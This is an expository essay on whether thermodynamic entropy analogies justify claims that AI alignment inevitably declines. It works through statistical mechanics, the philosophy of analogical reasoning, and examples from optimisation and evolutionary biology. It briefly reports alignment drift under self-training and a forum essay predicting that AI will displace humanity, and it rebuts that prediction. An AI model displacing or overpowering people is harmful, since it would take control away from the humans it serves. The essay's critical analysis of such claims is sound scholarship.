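# When physics analogies support conclusions about AI alignment drift

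## What the second law says and what alignment drift means

Alignment is the degree to which the behaviour or goals of an artificial intelligence (AI) system match a stated standard of what people intend. Some researchers argue that a system that keeps learning only from its own outputs must lose alignment, much as an isolated gas must gain entropy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, treat safety as a highly ordered, low-entropy state that this kind of learning erodes. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, proposes a similar law for any learning system that nobody keeps correcting. How well the comparison supports such a conclusion depends on what the second law of thermodynamics implies about the gas, which is less than people often assume.

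### Counting arrangements

If a partition holds a gas in the left half of a box and you remove it, the gas spreads until it fills the box evenly, and nobody has ever seen it go back on its own. Thermodynamics, the nineteenth-century science of heat and work, describes this one-way behaviour with a quantity called entropy, which increases as the gas spreads. Statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of bulk matter by the motions of its molecules, accounts for the increase by counting the ways the molecules can be arranged.

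The counting needs two levels of description. A microstate gives the exact position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate gives only what someone could measure at human scale: pressure, temperature, how much of the gas sits on each side. Many microstates share a macrostate, since swapping two molecules leaves the pressure as it was. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, S = k log W, makes the entropy S of a macrostate the natural logarithm of the number W of microstates that realise it, multiplied by a constant k of 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (In classical mechanics positions and velocities vary continuously, so W is strictly a volume in the space of possible states. The idea is the same.)

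If we record only whether each of 100 molecules is on the left or the right, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Only one has every molecule on the left, so W = 1 and S = 0. There are 100!/(50! × 50!) arrangements with 50 on each side, about 1.01 × 10²⁹, so S ≈ 66.8k. If all arrangements are equally likely, someone who looks at random moments will see an even split about 8% of the time, between 40 and 60 molecules on the left about 96% of the time, and all of them on the left once in 1.27 × 10³⁰ looks on average.

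As the number of molecules, N, grows, a larger share of the possible arrangements is close to an even split. The number on one side typically differs from half the total by a fraction 1/√N of that half. This is 10% for 100 molecules and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³, a realistic number for a visible quantity of gas.

However, counting arrangements does not by itself show that the molecules will spread out. If the 100 molecules were frozen in place on the left, they would stay there, however many even arrangements exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) raises this objection to defining equilibrium as the macrostate with the most arrangements, since a system that never changed would still have an equilibrium by that definition. Solids are a less artificial example. Their molecules oscillate about fixed places in a lattice, so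 a solid explores only a small part of the states that its energy would allow. Frigg and Uffink therefore hold that an explanation of why gases spread needs some premise about how the molecules move, as well as the size of the largest macrostate. Lazarovici and Reichert think the explanation can do without such a premise, but Frigg and Uffink are plainly right about the frozen box, at least.

### The conditions on the law

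*A brief introduction to fluctuation theorems* (Martins, Malavazi and colleagues, 2025) gives the second law for a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T as dS ≥ δQ/T, where dS is the change in the system's entropy and δQ is the heat that flows in. If heat flows out, δQ is negative and the entropy may fall. The formula reduces to the familiar dS ≥ 0 only when the system exchanges no heat.

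In physics, an isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, a closed system can exchange energy but not matter, and an open system can exchange both. The inside of a refrigerator with its door shut is a closed system, and its entropy falls whenever the motor runs. If the motor draws 1,000 joules of heat out of an interior at 275 kelvin (about 2°C), the interior loses 1,000/275, or 3.64, joules per kelvin of entropy. If the motor uses 300 joules of electrical work, 1,300 joules of heat go into a kitchen at 295 kelvin, and the kitchen gains 4.41 joules per kelvin. Total entropy rises by 0.77 joules per kelvin, as the second law requires, even though the interior's entropy falls. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules by sight, seems to do the refrigerator's job without any work, but only if one ignores the information it handles.

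A system can lose entropy without a supply of energy. A cup of coffee on a table, for example, loses entropy as it cools. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute an inevitable rise in entropy to "a closed system that lacks continuous external energy input"; the condition is that the system is isolated.

The law also presupposes a coarse description. If we follow every molecule exactly, the entropy never rises. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, trace this to Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, which says that a region of possible states keeps its volume as it moves, however much it stretches and folds. As the gas spreads, the region thins into filaments that run through the whole space of states. An observer who can tell only which coarse cell the system occupies loses track of the filaments, so the entropy rises in that observer's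 description. The cells also have to suit the dynamics. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the probability of the next cell depends only on the present cell, not on earlier ones. They say it is an open problem which real systems have a description even approximately like this.

Finally, the system has to start with low entropy. If a gas already fills its box, its entropy can't rise further and only fluctuates. In a laboratory, the entropy starts low because someone put the partition in. Explaining why the universe as a whole started with low entropy is a serious problem, because the counting that makes higher entropy likely in the future makes it just as likely in the past. Without an assumption about the start, that counting would imply that a half-melted ice cube was probably a puddle a few minutes earlier. The philosopher David Albert therefore postulates that the universe began with very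 low entropy. This postulate is called the Past Hypothesis, and philosophers still dispute whether it is a law of nature or just a fact about how the universe happened to begin.

### Why the law is statistical

In 1872 Boltzmann thought he had proved that in a dilute gas a quantity H, in effect the entropy with its sign reversed, can only fall or stay constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* notes that this result, the H-theorem, went beyond the second law, which doesn't address entropy away from equilibrium or whether entropy increases monotonically (without ever falling).

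In 1876, Josef Loschmidt raised a difficulty with deriving the second law from Newton's laws, which work equally well backwards. If one molecule in a container moves while all the others lie still on the floor, collisions gradually spread its energy among them. If every velocity were then reversed, the molecules would retrace their paths until one had all the energy again and the rest lay still on the floor. Every history in which entropy rises has a reversed history in which it falls. The laws of motion permit both, so no one can prove from those laws alone that entropy always rises.

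Boltzmann replied that the states that lead to falling entropy are so improbable that we can ignore them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because any reasonable assignment of probabilities gives a state and its velocity-reversed counterpart the same weight. In 1894, Burbury and Bryan traced the problem to Boltzmann's assumption that the velocities of two molecules are statistically independent before they collide. If we assume independence after the collision instead, the same derivation implies that entropy falls. The theorem's direction of time therefore came from a statistical assumption that doesn't follow from mechanics.

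Ernst Zermelo added a second objection in 1896, based on a theorem of Henri Poincaré's. A mechanical system confined to a finite region of states, such as a gas in a box, will return arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, for almost every starting point, so its entropy cannot rise forever. The usual answer is that a system with many molecules would take far too long to return for anyone to see it. Suppose the 100 molecules took up a new random arrangement every nanosecond. They would all be on the left about once in 40 trillion years, some three thousand times the age of the universe, while ten molecules would all be there about once a microsecond.

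Modern accounts of why gases reach equilibrium mostly accept both objections and give up strict irreversibility. They try to explain why a system spends nearly all its time at or near maximum entropy, or why entropy is overwhelmingly more likely to rise than to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* describes another reading, by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, that can preserve a claim of steady change. They took Boltzmann's equation to be about a large collection of systems that all start in the same condition. The state that dominates the collection can move steadily towards equilibrium even though each individual system eventually moves away from it again.

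Since the 1990s physicists have been able to say exactly how often entropy falls. The results go by the name of fluctuation theorems, and Sevick, Prabhakar and colleagues (2007), in *Fluctuation Theorems*, review the main ones. Let Ω be the energy that a system dissipates along a path, made dimensionless, which in simple cases is the entropy produced in units of k. Then for any value A

p(Ω = A) / p(Ω = −A) = e^A.

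Paths that produce one unit of entropy outnumber paths that consume one unit by only 2.7 to 1. For ten units the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and for a hundred it is about 10⁴³ to 1. Since Ω grows with the size of the system and the length of time, reversals are too rare to see in large systems watched for long periods. The second law still holds on average, because the average of Ω over all paths is never negative. *Partial Measurements of Quantum Systems* (2021) derives a version of the equality, observes that it requires at least small falls in entropy, and calls the claim that entropy never falls a "narrow (and sometimes false) statement". *The Fluctuation Theorem for Stochastic Systems* extends the equality from deterministic mechanics to systems whose motion is partly random.

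Experimenters first confirmed this in 2002, when one group trapped a microscopic bead with a laser beam and moved the beam slowly through the surrounding fluid. Dragging the bead took work on average, but the group also recorded stretches, some lasting two or three seconds, in which the random jostling of the fluid pushed the bead along and did work on the trap.

### The terms borrowed from information theory

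Arguments that apply the second law to AI usually use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution p is its average uncertainty, H(p) = −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

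If a physical system has W equally probable microstates, its Shannon entropy H is log W, and multiplying H by Boltzmann's constant k gives its thermodynamic entropy. One bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. This conversion holds for distributions over the microstates of a physical system. Shannon's formula also applies to the letters in a novel or the answers of a chatbot, but the entropy calculated there has no associated temperature, and no law of increase applies to it.

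The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p||q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how badly a distribution q approximates a distribution p. It is zero only when the two are the same, and its value depends on their order. If a coin is fair and a gambler believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence of the belief from the truth is 0.74 bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the gambler believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

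Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. If the friend guessed without looking, it would carry none.

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. For example, a machine that works today might have a 10% chance of being broken tomorrow, and a machine that is broken today a 30% chance of working tomorrow. A stationary distribution, written ρ, is a probability distribution over the states that the chain leaves unchanged. Here it is 75% working and 25% broken, because the probability of going from working to broken then equals the probability of going from broken to working (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3). If the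 machine starts with a 50% chance of working, that chance rises to 60% the next day, then to 66%, 69.6% and on towards 75%.

The Shannon entropy of that machine's state falls from 1 bit towards 0.81. This violates no law of physics. In a chain with finitely many states, Shannon entropy can fall from some starting points unless the uniform distribution is stationary. That condition holds for equal-sized cells of an isolated gas, but it need not hold for an arbitrary random process.

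### Alignment and its drift

Measuring alignment requires first choosing a standard, such as a written policy or the verdicts of a panel of human judges. Wang and colleagues use a reference distribution, π*, which gives every possible output the probability that a fully aligned system would give it. They do not assume that anyone could write π* down. They measure misalignment at round t of training by the divergence D(π*||Pₜ), where Pₜ is the distribution from which the system draws its training data in that round.

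The stationary distribution ρ describes where a process settles, if it settles, while π* describes what people want from it. The two may be far apart, close together or identical. If a loop settled at π* from a worse starting point, running it would have improved its alignment.

Alignment drift is a change in alignment, for better or worse, over successive modifications of a system, though writers on the subject often mean a change for the worse. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, uses "value drift" for a rise in the entropy of a model's behaviour over a series of interactions, while Wang and colleagues mean a decline over rounds of retraining. Suppose testers put the same 1,000 requests to each version of a system and count the answers that meet a given standard. Scores that fluctuate (900, 920, 890, 910) and scores that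 only rise (900, 920, 930, 935) both count as drift.

Monotone drift is a much stronger claim. If Aₜ is alignment at round t, monotone decline means that Aₜ₊₁ ≤ Aₜ at every round, as in scores of 900, 880, 870 and 865. A system that improves in even one round does not satisfy this, even if it usually gets worse or is worse after fifty rounds than it was at the start. Monotone decline in an average over many systems also does not imply monotone decline in each one. As with the Ehrenfests' collection of gases, the mean score of a hundred training runs could fall every round while dozens of the individual runs were improving.

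A monotone decline also need not reach the lowest possible score. If an average score starts at 900 and its distance from 800 halves each round, it goes to 850, 825, 812.5 and so on, falling every round but never below 800.

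## When an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument that alignment must fall because entropy must rise seems to be an argument by analogy. It infers that because two systems are alike in some respects, a further feature of one is also present in the other. Such inferences are sometimes right. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people showed that it did. But in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to expect living things on other planets because they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons, as the Earth does, and nobody has found life on them so far.

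### Likenesses, connections and facts

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave an influential account of what makes some analogies better than others. Paul Bartha describes it in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hesse borrowed three terms from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the features we know two systems share, and the negative analogy is their known differences. The neutral analogy is what we know about one system but have not yet checked in the other. Predictions come from the neutral analogy.

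Hesse also distinguished similar properties from similar causal relations. Mars and the Earth both rotate, but this shared property supports a conclusion about life on Mars only if rotation helps to cause life on Earth and could do the same on Mars. Reid listed shared properties but did not causally link any of them to life. Schaumann had a stronger analogy, because meperidine resembles morphine in chemical structure, and a drug's structure affects what it does in the body.

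For Hesse, an analogy also fails if the two systems differ in something essential to the causal explanation. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, since it flows from where there is more of it to where there is less. But the amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and by the mid-nineteenth century Joule and others had shown that the amount of heat doesn't, because heat and work can be converted into each other.

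Bartha requires two things of an analogy. The source (the system we already understand) must have a clear connection between the shared features and the feature we want to infer. The target (the system we are asking about) must have no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding there. Bartha thinks it is too strict to require a causal relation, because that would rule out every analogy in mathematics. It would also rule out Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that metal points would attract lightning, which rested on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory rather than on a known cause.

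His example comes from geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the guess, we should look at why the result holds for rectangles. A rectangle with sides a and b has area ab, which is at most ((a + b)/2)², with equality only when a = b. This follows from a general inequality between products and averages that also holds for three numbers, and there is no obvious reason the argument should fail for boxes.

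John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that a fact about the particular systems licenses an analogical inference. He calls this the fact of the analogy, and he denies that any list of requirements can sort good analogies from bad ones. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon grow until they joined the advancing sunlight. He concluded that they were mountain tops, which on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. The fact that licensed his conclusion was that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon just as they do on Earth. Given that fact, we can use geometry to infer the mountains and calculate their height, which Galileo put at up to four miles, and the Earth serves only as a familiar example of a lit, uneven surface.

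Norton's cases also show that the same analogy may support some conclusions and not others. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. According to the model, a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in total resists splitting only if Z²/A is below about 42. For uranium-238 the value is 92²/238, or about 35.6, which is fairly close to the limit, and uranium does split fairly easily. But the model also puts the energy levels of nuclei too far apart. Physicists learned this by measuring, and could not have learned it by counting the similarities and differences between nuclei and drops.

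Bartha objects that Norton's view gives little guidance when we don't yet know whether two systems share the relevant fact, which is often when people use analogies. The objection is fair if the aim is to decide which guesses are worth testing. It has less force against using Norton's standard here, because someone who says that alignment *must* decline is claiming much more than a guess.

### Suggestion, support and proof

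On its own, the result about rectangles is only a reason to investigate boxes. It gives some support to the conjecture about boxes if we also know why it holds and see nothing about a third dimension that would undermine that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of support can ever confirm a hypothesis, meaning raise its probability. Bartha doubts it because the similarities were usually already known, so pointing them out adds no new evidence.

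A proof can establish a conclusion without relying on an analogy. If a box has edges a, b and c, its faces have areas ab, bc and ca, and the product of those three areas is the square of the volume. For a fixed total area, the product, and therefore the volume, is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The same theorem applies to rectangles, but the proof for boxes does not depend on the rectangle case.

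Two subjects can share a formula without sharing any important theorems. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Similarly, Shannon's formula fits both a gas and a chatbot's answers, but that alone is no reason to expect the answers to behave like the gas.

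### A hard case: black holes and laboratory fluids

Physicists and philosophers have argued in unusual detail about the analogy between black holes and moving fluids. In 1975 Stephen Hawking showed, on certain assumptions, that a black hole should give off faint thermal radiation, as a warm object does. His calculation applied quantum theory to light and matter but treated spacetime as a fixed, smooth background. Nobody has detected the radiation. If the black hole were as heavy as the sun, the radiation's temperature would be about 60 billionths of a kelvin, tens of millions of times colder than the microwave radiation that fills space. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, compares detecting it to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb.

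William Unruh had proposed a substitute in 1981. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound travels through it, sound from beyond that point cannot get back upstream, much as light cannot get out of a black hole. Sound in such a flow obeys an equation of the same form as the one Hawking used. Unruh therefore predicted that a "dumb hole" would give off thermal sound at a temperature

T = (ħ/2πk) × dv/dr,

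where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, k is Boltzmann's constant and dv/dr is how sharply the flow speeds up as it passes the speed of sound. If the speed rises by a millimetre per second over each thousandth of a millimetre, T is 1.2 billionths of a kelvin. This is colder still, but an experimenter can reach both sides of the horizon and look for matching pairs of sound waves, which nobody can do with a black hole. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported such pairs in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a very cold gas whose atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. Even an enthusiast for these experiments, writing in *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025), accepts that they reproduce only how waves move through a given spacetime, and not the laws by which spacetime itself changes.

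The experiments bear on a known weak point in Hawking's calculation. If we trace the escaping radiation back to the horizon, its wavelength shrinks far below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the description of spacetime as smooth to fail. A fluid has a similar limit, since it is not continuous at distances shorter than the spacing of its atoms. If dumb holes radiate despite this limit, black holes may too.

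Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argue that such experiments can confirm Hawking's prediction. Their argument requires that the fluid model is adequate for the fluid, that Hawking's model is adequate for black holes, and that the two models have the same mathematical form. They also argue from "universality". Calculations and experiments on several kinds of fluid are meant to show that the radiation does not depend on the medium's microscopic details. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues restate the case in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016).

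Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose universality has a 50% chance of being true, and Hawking's model has a 90% chance of being right about black holes if universality holds and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The model then has a 60% chance of being right overall. A laboratory detects thermal sound, a result four times as likely with universality as without it. This raises the probability of universality to 80% and that of Hawking's model to 78%. A second result of the same strength, in a different fluid, raises the model's probability to 86%. More experiments of this kind can't raise it past 90%, because the model would still have a 10% chance of being wrong even if universality were certain. Dardashti and colleagues find that their analysis generally produces such a ceiling, so Thébault's hope that the support might become conclusive looks too optimistic.

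Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument is circular. Nobody has established that Hawking's model describes real black holes, and if it does, they radiate regardless of what happens in a fluid. Using probabilities doesn't help, in their view, because choosing different figures, 90% and 30%, already presupposes a connection between fluids and black holes. Someone who sees no connection would use 60% for both, and no fluid experiment would change that figure. They find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us ever surer of Hawking radiation "without ever looking at a black hole". They also note that the best-known universality calculation assumes that relativity breaks down at very short distances, which other experiments have made unlikely.

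Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) argue in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* that this objection would also rule out good evidence. Galileo had no separate test of whether light travels in straight lines on the moon, yet what he saw was surely some evidence of mountains. Nappo and Cangiotti agree that the universality argument is weak, and they base a more modest case on physical similarities between the two systems, following Hesse.

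Crowther and colleagues are right to question whether black holes belong in the same class as the fluids, because an experiment on a fluid cannot show this by itself. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and there may be some. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) cites many observations of the early universe in support of the general theory that Hawking used, though Crowther and colleagues regard the tests of it from that period as controversial. How much we can learn about black holes from the fluids depends on how good that other evidence is.

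Learning systems are much easier to study directly than black holes. Researchers can retrain a model on its own outputs and measure what happens, so they have less need for a physical analogue such as a gas.

### The four questions

Hesse, Bartha and Norton disagree about a good deal, but all of them would want to know why the gas behaves as it does and whether the same reason applies to the learning system. For a claim that some quantity can move in only one direction, this comes down to four questions:

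1. What are the states, and what is the quantity?
2. Which assumption about the dynamics makes that quantity monotone in physics?
3. Has anyone shown that the assumption holds in the new subject?
4. Does the quantity track what we care about?

Hesse's comparison of properties can't begin until we know what corresponds to the arrangement of the molecules and what corresponds to the entropy. The assumption about the dynamics is Bartha's connection in the source. Showing that it holds in the new subject supplies the fact that Norton requires, which Crowther and colleagues find missing for black holes. We add the question about what we care about to their accounts because a theorem about entropy may have no bearing on what people want.

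For a gas, the states are coarse cells of positions and velocities, and the quantity is entropy. In the statistical description, entropy does not fall if the gas is isolated, the cells are of equal size, and the next cell depends only on the present one. Entropy also tracks wasted work, which engineers care about. The refrigerator whose motor used 300 joules raised total entropy by 0.77 joules per kelvin. Multiplying that by the kitchen's temperature of 295 kelvin gives 227 joules, the amount of work a perfect refrigerator would have saved.

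The same questions can be answered equally well for a pack of cards, without any physics. The states are the possible orders of the 52 cards, and the quantity is the Shannon entropy of an onlooker's probabilities for those orders. Suppose the dealer shuffles without looking, so that the moves don't depend on how the cards lie. Any particular sequence of moves turns different orders into different orders, so the entropy stays the same. Not knowing which sequence the dealer used can't reduce the onlooker's uncertainty, so the entropy never falls. Entropy is also a sensible thing to measure if the players want an unpredictable deal. The theorem already establishes the conclusion, so a comparison with the gas would only illustrate it.

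Small changes to the card-shuffling example can stop it from supporting the conclusion. If the dealer peeks and moves the aces to the top, the assumption fails and the entropy can fall. If the dealer only cuts the pack at a random point, and everyone knows its starting order, the first cut raises the entropy from zero to 5.7 bits and more cuts don't change it, whereas a thorough shuffle would give 226 bits. Entropy is also the wrong quantity for someone playing patience, who wants a deal that can be won. Shuffling can only improve the player's chances if the starting order is unwinnable and can only harm them if it is winnable, but the entropy rises in both cases.

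Writers on alignment drift do not all choose the same quantity, so each argument needs its own answers to the four questions. Good answers to all four would amount to a theorem about learning systems, and the gas analogy would no longer be needed. Without them, the analogy is at most a reason to investigate.

### Opposite conclusions from one law

Two essays on an internet forum show that the second law of thermodynamics settles little when nobody asks these questions. *Why entropy means you might not have to worry as much about superintelligent AI* takes entropy to mean that disorder tends to increase in any system. It argues that even a very powerful AI has to predict the world by rules of thumb, and that its errors accumulate until its predictions are no better than noise. It concludes that no single AI can stay dominant forever and that a weaker rival always has a chance.

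Another forum essay starts from the same law and concludes that AI will displace humanity. On this account, the universe moves toward maximum entropy by the best available route, and living things speed this up because creating order locally increases disorder elsewhere. AI systems can multiply and create order faster than people can, so the essay concludes that they will outcompete us and that human existence as we know it will probably end.

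The quantity in the reassuring essay is forecast error, not thermodynamic entropy. Errors grow in many forecasts, but a forecaster can take new measurements and start again, as weather services do every day. Growing errors also don't particularly help the weaker rival, whose own forecasts go wrong too, probably sooner. A reader's comment under the essay raises a separate problem, that the essay assumes good people will build good AI. If that were so, the alignment problem would be more or less solved.

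The alarming essay uses "entropy" in the thermodynamic sense and treats the universe as an isolated system, which is reasonable enough. But the second law requires only that total entropy not fall, and it sets no rate at which entropy must rise. Coffee cools far more slowly in a vacuum flask than in an open cup, yet both obey the law. Total entropy can also rise whether or not humans survive, so the law gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

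## How entropy has been used well and badly outside physics

Several fields have borrowed from thermodynamics more successfully than those two essays. Chip designers lay out circuits with a search method modeled on the cooling of metal, and biologists have found a quantity that, under certain conditions, evolution can only increase. In both cases, researchers identified the assumption that the result in physics depends on, then either built it into the new system or worked out when it holds.

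### Cooling as a search method

Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and letting it cool slowly. The heat shakes atoms out of poor arrangements, and slow cooling gives them time to settle into a regular, low-energy crystal, whereas fast cooling traps defects.

In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983), Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi applied this idea to problems with too many possible answers to check. A travelling salesman, for example, wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A program that starts with any route and accepts only small changes that shorten it will often get stuck on a route that no small change can improve, even though much shorter ones exist.

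Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a longer route. It uses a rule that Nicholas Metropolis and his coworkers devised in 1953 to simulate molecules at a fixed temperature. The program proposes a small random change and accepts it if the route gets no longer. If the route gets longer by Δ, the program accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T is just a number the programmer chooses, here in kilometres. With T at 10 km, the program accepts a 5 km detour with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. With T at 1 km, the probability is e^(−5), or 0.7%. The programmer starts with a high T and lowers it gradually, so the program accepts many detours at first and few later.

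The four questions have good answers for this method. The states are routes. If many copies of the program run at a fixed T, the quantity that never rises is a free energy, which is the average length of their routes minus T times the Shannon entropy of the distribution over routes. It never rises because the Metropolis rule preserves the Boltzmann distribution, in which a route of length L has probability proportional to e^(−L/T). The programmer writes the rule that makes routes behave like atoms, so nobody has to find out whether they do. When T is low, the free energy is nearly the same as the average length, which is what the salesman wants to minimize.

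Kirkpatrick and colleagues say that their method, simulated annealing, rests on a "detailed analogy with annealing in solids". The analogy suggested the method's rule, but it is the mathematics of the rule that guarantees a sufficiently slow cooling schedule will find the shortest route with near certainty. Such a schedule can take longer than checking every route. When many copies of the program run, the Shannon entropy of their routes also usually falls during the search, as the copies gather in a few short routes.

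### Boltzmann machines and diffusion models

In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others built the Boltzmann distribution into a neural network, which they called a Boltzmann machine. Each unit of the network is either on (1) or off (0). In the simplest version a pattern s of ons and offs has energy

E(s) = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The network produces each pattern with probability proportional to e^(−E). If it has only two units and their connection has strength 2, both are on 71% of the time. With no connection, they would both be on 25% of the time.

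Training weakens the connection between two units if they are on together more often in the network's own patterns than in the data, and strengthens it if they are on together less often. Suppose both units are on in half of the training examples, and the connection starts at a strength of 2. The rule lowers the strength to about 1.10, where the network also has both units on half the time. Each small adjustment reduces the KL divergence D(data||network), provided the frequencies are exact. The "energy" isn't measured in joules, but this does no harm, because the designers defined it to make Boltzmann's formula true.

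Diffusion models, which generate many of today's synthetic images, use an idea from the physics of spreading. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015. The method starts with a real image and repeatedly adds a little random noise. If each step multiplies every pixel's value by √0.99 and adds noise with a variance of 0.01, only 0.7% of the original value remains after 1,000 steps. The image ends up in much the same featureless state whatever it looked like at first, just as a gas fills its box wherever it started.

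A neural network then learns from many noised images how to undo one small step of noising. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. This breaks no law of physics, since the computer runs on electricity and the network has stored information about what images look like. The noising steps move only toward noise because their designers chose that direction, and with the right information the designers can also run a process that moves the other way.

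### What evolution can only increase

Population genetics is a harder test because biologists can't choose the rules of evolution to suit a theorem. Even so, Sella and Hirsh (2005) show in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that some standard models of evolution have the same mathematics as some thermodynamic systems.

In these models everyone in a population has the same genotype most of the time. Occasionally a mutant appears, and its descendants either take over the whole population or die out before the next mutant arrives. According to extracts in *markovian* (2010), a blog of reading notes, this requires the population size N times the mutation rate to be much less than 1. In one such model, the Moran process, a single mutant of fitness fⱼ takes over a population of fitness fᵢ with probability

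π(i → j) = (1 − fᵢ/fⱼ) / (1 − (fᵢ/fⱼ)ᴺ).

Suppose there are two genotypes, A and B, B is 1% fitter, and mutation is equally likely in either direction. In a population of 100, a B mutant takes over a population of A with probability 1.57%, and a harmful A mutant takes over a population of B with probability 0.59%. In the long run, the population has genotype B 73% of the time. With 1,000 individuals, the odds would favour B by about 20,000 to 1.

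So a small population behaves like a hot gas, in which random motion often overcomes the pull towards low energy. *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Barton and Coe, 2009) sets out the correspondence for a wider class of models. Population size corresponds to inverse temperature, and the logarithm of average fitness corresponds to negative energy. The quantity that increases is called free fitness. Iwasa had already defined it by analogy with free energy, as *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) recounts. In the two-genotype example, where A has a fitness of 1, free fitness is N − 1 = 99 times the average logarithm of fitness, plus the Shannon entropy. The table gives its value for a thousand separate populations of 100.

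| The thousand populations | 99 × average log fitness | Shannon entropy | Free fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All B | 0.985 | 0 | 0.985 |
| Half A, half B | 0.493 | 0.693 | 1.186 |
| Long-run mixture, 73% B | 0.717 | 0.585 | 1.302 |

If all the populations start with B, their average fitness falls as they approach the long-run mixture. If half start with each genotype, their entropy falls. So neither average fitness nor entropy always increases in such a system. Free fitness rises from all three starting points.

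*Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013) states the theorem with its conditions: free fitness increases monotonically if the fitness of each genotype stays fixed over time and the process has an equilibrium. The same paper analyses a trait that depends on many genes inherited as a single block. For this trait, the probabilities of the states settle down, but populations keep circulating among the states, so the process has no equilibrium in the required sense. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (Kinney, 2026) still uses free fitness, under the explicit conditions that mutations are rare and mutation rates are reversible. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* questions the correspondence between population size and temperature, stating that the two can be merged only if the environment's properties are fixed and that it is safer to keep them separate.

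Free fitness does not always track what people care about either. A plant breeder wants high yields, and high entropy does not make up for low ones. Barton and Coe show that populations tend to drift towards states that can arise in many ways, and that this may leave them well below peak fitness. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) states more generally that there is "certainly no universal law about the increase of fitness in evolution".

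Sella and Hirsh also find no law of decline. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta had suggested that most of the mutations that take over a population are slightly harmful, but Sella and Hirsh argue that this doesn't imply every species is getting steadily worse, because one large improvement can make up for many small losses. They also show that in their models' steady state, harmful and beneficial replacements are equally common. In the example above, a population of B is less likely to be taken over by its rival, but there are more such populations, and the two effects cancel exactly (73% × 0.59% ≈ 27% × 1.57%).

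### Ignoring the isolation condition

Some creationists argue that evolution breaks the second law, because it produces low-entropy organisms from high-entropy matter. But the Earth is not isolated, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space.

It is not quite enough to say that the Earth is open, since the exchange also has to be large enough. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, checks this. The Earth absorbs sunlight at a rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Dividing by a temperature of about 300 kelvin gives an entropy production of 4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin every second. (The sun is so much hotter that the entropy its light loses hardly matters.)

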